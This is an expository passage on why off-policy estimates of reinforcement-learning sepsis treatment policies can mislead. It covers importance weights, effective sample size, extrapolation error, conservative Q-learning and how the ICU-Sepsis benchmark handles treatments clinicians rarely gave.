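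A ranking of policies can also be good overall but wrong at the top, where the choice is made. Tang and Wiens therefore measured how much value was lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. With the weighted doubly robust estimator, the loss was sometimes more than 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. For all the methods, it fell almost to zero when they took the best of the five highest-ranked policies. Finding the best of five is easy in a simulator because one can run them all, but a hospital cannot do this.

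## What happens when the new policy departs from what clinicians did?

A new policy can improve on clinicians' decisions only where it differs from them, and the records hold the least evidence about those cases. Researchers call this *distributional shift*, a difference between the patients, conditions or treatments in the records and those that arise when the policy is in use. Moving a policy to another hospital can cause such a shift, but the policy also causes one on the original ward, among the same kind of patients, by choosing different treatments.

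Suppose a policy starts vasopressors earlier and gives less fluid than clinicians do. At the first decision only the treatments differ, but by the second day the patients do too, because more of them have had high doses of vasopressors and little fluid, a combination that may hardly occur in the records. Each further treatment the policy chooses for these patients can take them further from recorded practice.

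### Agreement at every step

Importance weights account for the difference between the new policy and what clinicians did by multiplying one factor per decision. When the new policy always recommends a single treatment for a given condition, a patient's record keeps a non-zero weight only if clinicians gave the recommended treatment at every step. If they do so with probability $p$ at each of 18 four-hour steps, or three days of care, the share of records with non-zero weight is $p^{18}$.

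If the new policy agrees with clinicians at each decision with probability $p = 0.9$, about 15% of trajectories count toward the estimate. The share falls to about 0.16% with $p = 0.7$ and about four in a million with $p = 0.5$. A data set the size of Gottesman and colleagues' test set, which had 3,855 patients, would contain about 580 matching patients in the first case, six in the second and almost certainly none in the third. In the second case, six patients, each with a weight of about 614, would determine the policy's estimated value, even though it agrees with clinicians at seven decisions out of ten.

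On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight under the policy that Gottesman and colleagues had learned. Only 167 had one under the fixed rule closest to ordinary practice, which always gives the treatment physicians most often chose for a patient's condition.

Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for the whole group. Short stays are more likely to match because they have fewer decisions at which the clinician and the policy can disagree. In theory, the rare long-stay patients who match have weights large enough to correct this imbalance, but a sample of this size may contain none. Discounting also favours survivors with short stays, so a policy can seem better merely because its matching patients left early.

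Policies that spread their recommendations over several treatments lose fewer patients, but their weights still become uneven. If all $m$ decisions are alike and there are many patients, the share of the data that a weighted estimate effectively uses is roughly

$$\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi_e(a)^2}{\pi_b(a)}\right)^{-m}$$

Suppose clinicians choose each of two treatments half the time. For a policy that chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the sum is 1.04, which leaves about half the data after 18 decisions. For an 80% and 20% split, the sum is 1.36, which leaves about 0.4% after the same number of decisions.

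Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this exponential growth in variance the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. Weighted importance sampling often has lower variance, but it generally does not remove the exponential dependence on the number of steps. The theoretical review *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes that importance sampling is limited to target policies very close to the behaviour policy.

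The number of steps depends partly on the time interval the researcher chooses. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared intervals of one, two, four and eight hours. Their records covered up to 80 hours per patient, which makes up to 20 decisions at four-hour intervals and up to 80 at hourly ones. Treatment changes less over one hour than over four, so the new policy may agree with clinicians more often at each hourly step. Agreement would have to be much higher, though, to offset having four times as many factors in the product.

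### Counting the patients behind an estimate

The usual measure of this problem is the *effective sample size* (ESS):

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(W_1+W_2+\dots+W_n)^2}{W_1^2+W_2^2+\dots+W_n^2}$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single patient has nearly all the weight. If ten patients have weights of 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the weights add up to 20 and their squares to 132, so the ESS is $20^2/132$, or about 3.0. If the largest weight were 100 instead of 10, the sum would be 110 and the sum of squares 10,032, and the ESS would fall to about 1.2.

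Six of the ten patients have a non-zero weight in both cases, so counting them would not show the change. Gottesman and colleagues used "effective sample size" to mean the number of patients with non-zero weights. The formula never gives a number higher than this count, so their figure of 25 patients is an upper limit on what the formula would give.

An estimate with an ESS of 3 is about as good as one from a random sample of three patients only if the weights are weakly correlated with the quantity being averaged. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, states that the variance of a weighted average is then roughly the ordinary variance divided by the ESS. Hospital data often violate this condition because the severity of a patient's illness affects both the we ​ights and the returns. Severely ill patients receive more varied treatment, stay longer and die more often.

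### A sepsis policy with an ESS of 1.9

A language-model policy for treating sepsis shows how little data can support a favourable result. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), Pei, Bo and colleagues trained a language model to predict which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses a clinician would give. At each four-hour step, their system draws eight suggestions from the model, and a separate value model, trained on patients' outcomes, chooses among them. The researchers calculated the exact probability that this procedure would choose each treatment. Importance weighting requires these probabilities, which free text from a language model does not supply.

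Pei and colleagues evaluated the policy on 500 patients from MIMIC-III, scoring survival +1 and death −1. The weighted doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the policy and 0.667 for clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Without discounting, an average of 0.881 would mean that about 6% of patients die, whereas 15.2% of the test patients died. They do not present the result as a change in mortality.

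The policy's effective sample size (ESS) was 1.9 out of 500 patients. The average weight was 1 and the largest was 333, so one patient had about two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers limited each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and 47.06% of the ratios would otherwise have fallen outside that range. The table compares this policy with others they tested on the same patients.

| Policy | ESS of 500 | Ratios clipped | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate |
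|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as modelled | 500 | 0% | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Neural network imitating clinicians | 2.46 | 0.19% | −0.481 | 0.583 |
| Language model with value-based selection | 1.9 | 47.06% | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Highest-valued of all 25 treatments | 1.09 | 91.79% | 0.931 | 0.684 |
| Random treatment | 1.0 | 0.84% | −1.498 | 0.395 |

The researchers trained the imitating network to predict clinicians' choices, using the same design as the model that supplied the clinicians' probabilities. It started from different random values, and a sampling setting made it favour the most likely treatments more strongly. Hardly any of its ratios needed clipping, but small differences in probability multiplied over a stay until two or three patients dominated the estimate. The problem is more severe for the random policy, whose estimate of −1.498 is below the lowest possible return.

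FQE uses no weights, so the ESS does not measure its reliability. But the doubly robust estimate starts from FQE's predictions, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods. The narrow interval is also weak support, because Pei and colleagues computed it by repeatedly resampling the same 500 patients while keeping the fitted models fixed, which cannot show how other patients with large weights would have fared.

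Effective sample sizes (ESS) this low also occur in evaluations that don't involve language models. Pei and colleagues cite an earlier sepsis evaluation by Lee and colleagues with an ESS of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), an analysis of a stroke registry, reports an ESS of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%.

### How withholding treatment can look beneficial

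With so few matching patients, estimates can be erratic, and they can also systematically favour a harmful policy. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control of sepsis treatment*, give the example of a policy that never treats critical patients. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so their trajectories get weights close to zero. Most of the deaths in the data are in those trajectories, so these deaths barely count in the estimate.

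Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are moderately ill and 200 are critical. Under usual care, 40 of the moderately ill patients and 100 of the critical patients die, for a total mortality of 14%. A new policy treats moderately ill patients as clinicians do but withholds treatment from critical patients, 90% of whom would then die. Its true mortality is (40 + 180) / 1,000, or 22%.

If clinicians withhold treatment from one critical patient in 1,000, there is about an 82% chance that the data contain no untreated critical patients. The 800 moderately ill patients then each have a weight of 1, and the 200 critical ones have a weight of 0. Weighted importance sampling gives a mortality of 40/800, or 5%, and the policy seems to prevent almost two-thirds of deaths. If the data instead contain one untreated critical patient, who dies, that patient's weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to about 58%. The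 estimator is consistent, so it would approach the true mortality of 22% with enough patients, but a hospital with 1,000 records will usually get 5%.

Correct importance weights average 1 over a large number of patients. In this example they average 0.8 when no untreated critical patient is present, which shows that part of the patient population is missing. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so the analyst will miss this shortfall unless they check the average weight separately.

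When Gottesman and colleagues applied weighted per-decision importance sampling to real data, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform every other policy, including the physicians'. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted toward that policy's estimate, and they were less ill to begin with.

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, found something similar for random treatment. They scored survival at +100 and death at −100 on sepsis records. Random treatment had the highest estimated value of any policy they tested, 97.9, which would mean that about 99% of patients survive. Usual care had a value of 71.6, or about 86% survival. The effective sample size (ESS) for random treatment was 1.6 out of 2,297.

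### Capping the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights. In the example of ten patients, suppose that the patient with a weight of 5 and one of those with a weight of 1 died, and the others survived. With a largest weight of 100, the weighted estimate of survival is 104/110, or 0.95. Capping that weight at 10 lowers the estimate to 14/20, or 0.70, and raises the ESS from 1.2 to 3.0.

The cap makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but it also introduces bias. If the weight of 100 was correct, that patient represented many others whom the policy would treat in the same way, and the cap removes most of them from the estimate. A tighter cap moves the estimate towards a plain average over the patients still included in it. The data don't show which cap best balances bias against variation.

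The largest possible weight also depends on whether the analyst caps the ratio at each step or the product of the ratios. Pei and colleagues capped the ratio at each step, but ten steps at the limit of 20 would still produce a weight of about 10 trillion. Sun and Tang instead capped the product at $1.438^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. This allows a weight of up to about 1,430 for an 80-hour record in four-hour steps and about 4 trillion for the same record in hourly steps. An analyst can also cut each trajectory short, but Liu and colleagues warn that the resulting bias is hard to control.

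*Softening* a fixed rule avoids weights of exactly zero. Sun and Tang evaluated a policy that followed the rule 90% of the time and the estimated clinicians' policy the other 10%. Each disagreement multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of 0. In the earlier example with $p = 0.7$ and 18 steps, softening raises the effective share of the data from about 0.16% to only 0.47%. The estimate is also for the softened policy, so it gives little information about a ward that would follow the rule every time.

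### Weighting conditions instead of whole stays

Trajectory weights also waste information. Suppose clinicians chose among 25 treatments at random at each of 18 steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that, with this kind of random behaviour policy, a moderately large data set could show how patients respond to every treatment in every common condition. Yet the chance that a patient's record matches a fixed rule at every step would be about 1 in $10^{25}$.

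The marginalised methods mentioned earlier avoid the long product. Liu and colleagues weight each recorded step by how common the patient's condition would be under the target policy. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that patients spend in condition $s$ under policy $\pi$, the weight of a step is

$$\frac{d_{\pi_e}(s)}{d_{\pi_b}(s)}\times\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

Their example is a ring of positions with two possible moves. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9, each step's treatment ratio is either 9 or 1/9, and after 18 steps a trajectory weight can be as large as $9^{18}$, or about $1.5\times10^{17}$. But both policies spend the same share of time at every position, so the first ratio, which compares those shares, is always 1. Each step's weight therefore equals its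 treatment ratio, which is at most 9.

In the ring, symmetry gives the first ratio. For patients, the analyst has to learn it from the records. Liu and colleagues use the fact that the ratio, written $w(s)$, has to balance. For processes that run indefinitely without discounting, the balance condition is

$$w(s')=\mathbb{E}\left[w(s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\;\middle|\;s'\right]$$

The average covers recorded steps that led to condition $s'$. If the target policy gives treatments that lead to $s'$ more often than clinicians did, the weight of $s'$ must rise accordingly. The method looks for weights that meet this requirement as closely as possible, and for discounted returns it adds a term for patients' starting conditions.

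Reweighting individual steps removes the penalty for long stays, but it requires a stronger assumption about the recorded condition. As with FQE, that condition has to contain everything about the patient's past that affects what happens next. When survival at the end of the stay is the only reward, any lasting effect of the first day's treatment has to be visible in the condition recorded at the last step. The records must also include every condition that the target policy would lead to. If early vasopressors produce a condition that clinicians never saw, the records contain no step to reweight.

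### Staying close to clinicians

Designing a policy that seldom departs from practice also keeps the weights even. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for low blood pressure in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, using 15,653 intensive-care stays. They learned a measure of how similar two patients are, then looked for groups of similar patients whom clinicians had treated differently. This reduced 102,844 recorded time points to 19 "decision regions". Their policies choose no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both in those regions, and follow usual practice elsewhere.

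The three learned policies each used a different reward. Their effective sample sizes were 705, 771 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. They stayed this high partly because each policy advises only where clinicians had already disagreed, so the records include patients who received each option. The method also treats consecutive hours in one region as a single decision, which leaves fewer factors to multiply. On a scale that combines blood pressure and death, the three policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30, better than current practice at −0.67.

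Under this design, the policies do not specify doses. If a patient received fluids and then vasopressors during one visit to a region, the method records "both" and loses the order, although the best order is disputed in sepsis care. The policies also cannot improve decisions on which clinicians agree, even if the clinicians are wrong.

Matsson and colleagues tested how a policy's closeness to clinicians' choices affects the evidence for its value. Their simplest policy always gives the treatment that clinicians most often chose for similar patients. Its estimated value in sepsis was 74.1, with an effective sample size (ESS) of 64 out of 2,297. A policy that chooses among the three most common treatments, in proportion to how often clinicians used them, had a value of 75.1 and an ESS of 629. Four reinforcement learning policies had values from 67.3 to 89.3, but their ESS was only 1.7 to 19.3.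 The records covered at most 24 hours, or six decisions, so longer stays would probably have given a lower ESS.

The better-supported policies have small estimated gains. An increase from 71.6 to 75.1 corresponds to about 1.75 percentage points in survival, and Matsson and colleagues do not guarantee that such policies outperform current practice. They also tried choosing, from the three most common treatments, the one with the best recorded outcomes. The estimated value rose to 85.3, but the effective sample size (ESS) fell from 629 to 6.9. Selecting for better outcomes removed most of the evidence gained by staying close to current practice, even though every treatment chosen was a common one.

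Pei and colleagues faced the same trade-off at a second hospital, where they had 571 patients and considered only vasopressor levels. They mixed each policy with their estimate of the clinicians' policy until no step's ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size in the tuning data was at least 10% of the patients. The language-model policy's advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random treatment, mixed in the same way, had an estimated value of 0.330, the same as the clinicians' treatment. This suggests the mixtures were too close to usual care for the comparison to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

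Staying close to what clinicians did can also preserve poor practice. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) studied 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians left treatment unchanged at 51.2% of visits where long-term blood glucose was above target, possibly because they lacked time or specialist experience. A learning method that penalises unusual treatments agreed with clinicians at 62.5% of all visits. It recommended intensifying treatment at 37.8% of the above-target visits, compared with 40.3% for clinicians. Resampling the training data to make rare treatments more common raised the method's figure to 76.1% but lowered its agreement with clinicians to 41.3%.

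A less restrained method in the same study produced a policy that matched the clinicians' treatment choices at only 1.5% of visits. Its WIS score of −3.055 was still better than the clinicians' −6.741. Patients had about 18 visits each, so few if any could have received the policy's treatments throughout, and the score depended on softened probabilities.

### Why a high ESS is not proof

A low ESS is good reason to distrust a weighted estimate, but a high ESS is a much weaker reason to trust one. In the example of withheld treatment, 800 patients had a weight of 1 and 200 had a weight of 0. The ESS was 800 out of 1,000, higher than in the study of low blood pressure, even though the policy raised mortality from 14% to 22%. The ESS measures how evenly the weight is spread among the patients who remain in the estimate, not whether they resemble the patients given a weight of 0.

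An overall ESS can also hide a gap in one group. In that example, an analyst who calculated the ESS for critical patients alone would find that none of them had any weight.

The ESS also cannot show whether the weights are correct. In the table of sepsis policies, the clinicians' policy has a perfect ESS of 500 because the researchers divided each modelled probability by itself, which gives a ratio of 1 at every step. A poor model of clinicians' behaviour would have the same ESS, so Pei and colleagues call the figure "an implementation identity". Capping the weights can also raise the ESS without adding patients, as it did in the ten-patient example, where the ESS rose from 1.2 to 3.0. Zhang and colleagues capped their weights at the 95th percentile, so part of their high ESS may come from the cap. They also acknowledge that, in some decision regions, patients who received different treatments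 may differ in unrecorded ways, which the ESS cannot detect.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' three policies recommended no treatment in the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, despite an effective sample size (ESS) above 700. They suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients and that the algorithm estimated little benefit from any treatment. They noticed the problem because their method produces only 19 recommendations, few enough for clinicians to read one by one.

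## Why do value estimates go wrong for treatments the records rarely show?

When a policy departs from what clinicians did, importance weighting has few matching patients to use. Methods that learn a Q-function still produce an estimate, because a regression model gives a value for any treatment in any condition, including combinations that no patient in the records had. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*, in which the model assigns unrealistic values to combinations missing from the data.

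Suppose that 60% of patients in a given condition survived without vasopressors, 70% on a low dose and 80% on a medium dose. A straight line through these figures predicts 90% survival at the next dose level, 100% at the one after and 110% beyond that. But survival may fall at high doses, because too much vasopressor causes harm. Adding patients at the recorded doses would make the line more precise but could not show where survival starts to fall. A neural network can fit a curve, but the records cannot determine its shape at doses clinicians never gave.

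### How one missing value spreads

Most of these methods learn by repeating the *Bellman update*, which sets the value of a recorded step to its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

As in the FQE regression, the reward $r$ and the next condition $s'$ come from the record, and the next treatment, $\pi(s')$, comes from the policy. If clinicians never gave that treatment in condition $s'$, the update uses the model's estimate as though it were an observed outcome.

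When the Q-function is a table with one entry per combination of patient state and treatment, the entry for an untried combination keeps whatever arbitrary number the analyst started with. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that learning from the records then gives the right answer to a different problem, in which the untried treatment ends the patient's stay and gives that number as the reward. In a neural network, the estimate for an untried combination does change, but only as a side effect of fitting other combinations.

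In the earlier two-drug example, 60% of unstable patients survived after drug C, and the value of giving B and then C was 0.78. Suppose instead that clinicians had never given C to unstable patients. In the records, 90% of stable patients survive with C and 80% without it, while 75% of unstable patients survive without it. A regression that assumes C helps everyone equally would predict 85% survival for unstable patients on C. Since four of the ten patients given B became unstable, the estimate for B followed by C becomes 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.88. The survival estimate at the second decision is 0.25 too high for unstable patients, which makes the value estimate at the first decision 0.10 too high, even though the records for the first decision are no worse than before.

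Fujimoto and colleagues give the general rule. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the true value minus the estimated one, $p$ the true probabilities of the next condition, $\hat p$ the frequencies in the records, and $\hat V(s')$ the estimated value of following the policy from $s'$. Then

$$\varepsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big]\big[r+\gamma\hat V(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\varepsilon(s',a')$$

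The first sum is the error from this step. It is large when the records misrepresent the treatment's effects, as they may if only three patients received it and all three happened to improve. The second sum adds the errors from the next step, weighted by how often the policy would lead patients there. A policy that seldom uses poorly recorded treatments therefore has little extrapolation error, even if the Q-function is badly wrong about those treatments.

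### Why fixed records never correct the error

When a program overrates an action, it can correct the estimate by trying the action and seeing the result, unless it learns only from fixed records. Fujimoto and colleagues showed this with a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward. One program controlled the robot and learned from the results over a million steps. A second program used the same learning algorithm on the same data but never controlled the robot while learning, and it performed much worse in every trial.

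The result was no better with other data. When the second program learned from a million steps taken by an expert, it soon began to choose actions the expert had never taken, because it extrapolated high values for them. Its value estimates then diverged. The estimates were also highly unstable when the program learned from a large, varied data set made by adding a lot of random noise to the actions.

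*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures in Atari games when a single policy produced all the data. Existing methods did worse than that policy, and methods that ignored extrapolation error did worst because the data lacked variety. Records from a ward where everyone follows the same protocol may have the same weakness.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy, *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), that lets the policy choose only among actions similar to those in the data. In the robot tests, it was the only method that always matched or beat the policy that generated the data. They also proved that a single example of each step is enough to evaluate such a policy without extrapolation error if an action always has the same result. But patients with the same recorded condition have different outcomes from the same treatment, and for such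 problems the proof may require an unlimited number of examples.

### Choosing the best of 25 uncertain values

Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but choosing the highest estimated value favours the positive ones. Suppose 25 dose combinations all have the same true value $q$, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest estimate is then, on average,

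$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\Big]\approx q+1.97\,\sigma$$

So the estimate for the best-looking combination is about two standard deviations too high, although that combination is no better than the other 24. If the true survival rate is 80% and each estimate comes from 64 patients, $\sigma$ is 0.05 and the best-looking combination appears to have a survival rate of about 90%. With 16 patients per combination, $\sigma$ is 0.10 and the apparent rate is nearly 100%.

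In practice, the errors are larger for rare combinations, which makes the problem worse. Suppose five of the 25 combinations are common, with $\sigma = 0.02$, and 20 are rare, with $\sigma = 0.10$. The combination with the highest estimate will almost always be a rare one, overestimated by about 0.19. A policy that follows the highest estimate will therefore recommend rare treatments even when they have no advantage.

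Policy-learning methods usually take this maximum inside the Bellman update, so the excess at one step enters the target for the step before. If new errors of the same idealised kind arise at each of 13 intervals and the discount factor is 0.95, the excess at the first decision is about 19 times the standard deviation of the error at a single step. A standard deviation of 0.02 would therefore add roughly 0.38 to the estimated value.

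This explains why Tang and Wiens got such poor rankings when they ranked policies by the values each learning algorithm assigned to its own policies. In the stroke-registry analysis *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, such values exceeded the FQE estimates by 5 to 131 times.

### Why FQE is milder but not immune

Le and colleagues built FQE from a policy-learning method by removing the maximum from its update. If an analyst chooses the policy to evaluate without looking at the estimates, positive and negative errors are equally likely, and random errors largely cancel across patients.

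FQE still needs a value for every treatment the policy would give. The 0.88 in the two-drug example is an FQE estimate, computed without taking a maximum. The error came from assuming that C helps everyone equally. This assumption skews the estimates for all unstable patients in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel.

The policy may also choose treatments because of errors that FQE will repeat. Testing on new patients reduces only some of these errors. Suppose half the variance of the 25 errors comes from chance differences between patients and half from the shape of the model, such as a straight line where the true dose response is curved. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the winning treatment is overrated by 0.10 in the data used to choose it. If the analyst fits the same kind of model to new patients, the chance error disappears on average but the error from the model's shape remains, so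 the treatment is still overrated by about 0.05. Splitting one hospital's records into training and test sets leaves the same treatments missing from both.

Le and colleagues also point to a problem in which FQE would need exponentially many records. As with a combination lock, only one exact sequence of choices leads to the reward, and hardly any records would contain that sequence.

### What pessimism fixes

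One response to overrated treatments is to lower the estimates for unusual ones deliberately. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the regression. Their *conservative Q-learning* (CQL) can evaluate a given policy $\pi$ by repeatedly minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

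The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman update. The first term lowers the values of treatments that the policy favours and raises those of treatments that clinicians favoured, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The second term keeps the estimates close to the recorded outcomes where these exist. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that a well-chosen penalty therefore mostly affects the values of treatments outside the data, which nothing else constrains.

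For a single decision, with no sampling or modelling error, the penalty lowers the policy's value by

$$\alpha\left(\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_b(a)}-1\right)$$

This sum also determines how fast the effective sample size shrinks. If clinicians give drug B 10% of the time, a policy that always gives B has a sum of 10, and with $\alpha = 0.02$ its value falls by 0.18. The value of a policy that always gives the usual drug falls by only about 0.002. The reduction depends only on how rarely clinicians give the treatment, not on whether it helps or harms patients.

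Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value with high probability. The proof assumes every treatment has some probability in every recorded condition, and the fewer patients a condition has, the larger $\alpha$ must be. The bound applies to the policy's average value, so the estimate may still be too high for individual treatments that clinicians gave often. They extended the proof to linear models and some neural networks but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

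In tests on the hopping robot, the CQL estimates, which include the penalty, were between 7 and 43 points below the return that the policy actually earned on three data sets. A common precaution, training several models and using the lowest of their predictions, gave overestimates ranging from about 2,500 points to 26 trillion. Even with 20 models, the lowest prediction was thousands of points too high, which is a reason to doubt that agreement between models means they are right.

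Pessimistic methods can also reject useful treatments. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL performed worse as the share of random data rose. Penalising unusual treatments can preserve poor practice, as it may have done in the diabetes study by Nambiar and colleagues. If a common treatment looks better in the records than it is because healthier patients received it, CQL keeps the treatment's estimated value close to those misleading outcomes.

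### How much data an estimate can require

Better features might seem to offer a way out. If an analyst could describe each condition and treatment by a few well-chosen numbers, a regression might extrapolate safely. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, tested this idea mathematically under generous assumptions. Every policy's Q-function is exactly a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the data vary as evenly as possible in all $d$ directions. With a single decision, ordinary regression then needs only a moderate amount of data. With $H$ decisions, they proved that there are problems where any method needs on the order of

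$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

samples to estimate a policy's value with a small, fixed error. For 10 features and 13 decisions that is about 1.2 billion, leaving aside a constant factor.

The proof uses a problem in which each step has several ordinary conditions and one that never appears in the data. The missing condition's features combine those of the ordinary ones so that its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs, where $d$ is the number of features. An analyst can calculate this value from the ordinary conditions, but doing so multiplies any error in their values by the same factor. With 10 features, the factor is about 2.24 per step, so the error grows about 35,000-fold over 13 steps. A difference in final rewards far too small to notice in the data therefore determines whether the policy is worth 0 or 1.

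The missing condition does not appear in the data at any step, including the first, so this problem violates overlap as defined earlier. Only the features have good coverage. Hospital records can be similar. Blood pressure, kidney function and drug dose may each span a wide range even though no patient had the particular combination that a policy would produce. Wang and colleagues also proved an exponential bound for data generated by a real policy, but for that result they had to assume less about how well the features describe the values.

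Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that covering the conditions themselves may not be enough either. In their problem, no combination of condition and treatment is more than 16 times as common under any policy as it is in the data, and the analyst knows that one of two candidate Q-functions is correct. The number of samples needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of distinct conditions. The result also applies to evaluating a given policy.

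This bound holds even for stays of only three steps. Estimation is difficult because the data mix conditions that patients can reach with similar-looking ones that no policy leads to, and the analyst needs a great deal of data to tell them apart. The cube root of a million conditions is only 100, but 47 measurements with ten levels each define $10^{47}$ conditions, whose cube root is more than $10^{15}$.

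Real records come from real policies, so they cannot contain unreachable conditions. For such data, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker bound that grows with the smallest of three quantities: one close to $S^{1/3}$, one exponential in how unevenly the data cover the conditions, and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about a million at a discount factor of 0.95.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that sepsis is one of them. Both sets of proofs also treat the data as separate steps. Hospital records link each patient's steps together, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether that would help. Wang and colleagues say their bound can be avoided if the new policy stays close enough to recorded practice, or if the model can represent the result of every Bellman update exactly. The second condition amounts to the zero misfit that Le and colleagues assumed for their complete algorithm.

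### Two answers from one sepsis benchmark

How a benchmark fills in the missing effects of rarely given treatments can decide which policy looks best. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark, simulates patients based on MIMIC-III hospital records so that researchers can test any policy on them. It has 713 conditions and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations. Its makers estimated what happens next only for the 2,238 combinations (13%) in which clinicians gave the treatment more than 20 times. The rest are *unsupported*, so the makers had to assume their effects.

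*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares two rules the software offers for unsupported treatments. The default rule gives an unsupported treatment the average effect of the supported treatments in the same condition. Under the harsher rule, any unsupported treatment kills the patient. Survival earns 1 and death earns 0, without discounting, so a policy's value is its survival rate in the benchmark.

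| Policy | Unsupported treatments have average effects | Unsupported treatments kill | Highest value consistent with the supported data | Chance of an unsupported treatment during a stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, supported treatments only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0% |
| BCQ, all treatments allowed | 0.802 | 0.705 | 0.838 | 13.3% |
| CQL, all treatments allowed | 0.785 | 0.762 | 0.798 | 3.6% |
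| Clinicians | 0.782 | 0.416 | 0.892 | 47.6% |
| Random treatment | 0.780 | 0.008 | 0.997 | 98.9% |

Under the default rule, random treatment is almost as good as clinicians' care, because an unsupported treatment acts like an average of the supported ones. The supported treatments are those that clinicians often gave, and there are only about three per condition. Choosing at random among all 25 treatments has the same effect as choosing at random among these few, so the random policy's results in the benchmark benefit from much of the clinicians' judgement.

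The harsh rule is no more realistic. It puts survival under clinicians' care at 41.6%, whereas 79% of the MIMIC-III sepsis patients studied by Gottesman and colleagues survived. It is useful as a lower limit, because no treatment can be worse than certain death. Alif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an interval for each policy, with the harsh value at the bottom. The default value is the top if unsupported treatments have *no hidden benefit*, meaning that none is better than the average of the supported ones. The benchmark's data cannot confirm this assumption. Without it, the top is the value the policy would have if every unsupported treatment saved the patient.

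One policy is *certified* as better than another when the bottom of its interval is above the top of the other's. For example, BCQ restricted to supported treatments scores 0.803, just above the 0.802 at the top of unrestricted BCQ's interval. Restricted BCQ is therefore certified as better, but only if unsupported treatments have no hidden benefit. If they had even about 5% of the largest possible hidden benefit, the order could reverse.

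Alif and colleagues applied the test to policies from 20 learning methods. When they assumed no hidden benefit, the test certified 46.3% of comparisons in which at least one policy used unsupported treatments. Without that assumption, it certified only 6.6%. In a separate set of 19 policies, the test certified none as better than clinicians or random treatment without the assumption.

### Why one certified comparison in ten was wrong

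ICU-Sepsis has no known true answer, so Alif and colleagues checked their method on a sepsis simulator and a collection of randomly generated decision problems. For each, they simulated hospital records, built a benchmark the same way ICU-Sepsis was built, and compared every certified claim with the true answer.

When the sepsis benchmark used the true probabilities for supported treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct. For the pairs the method left undecided, ranking by the default rule gave the wrong order 60.5% of the time, and ranking by the harsh rule did so 15.7% of the time.

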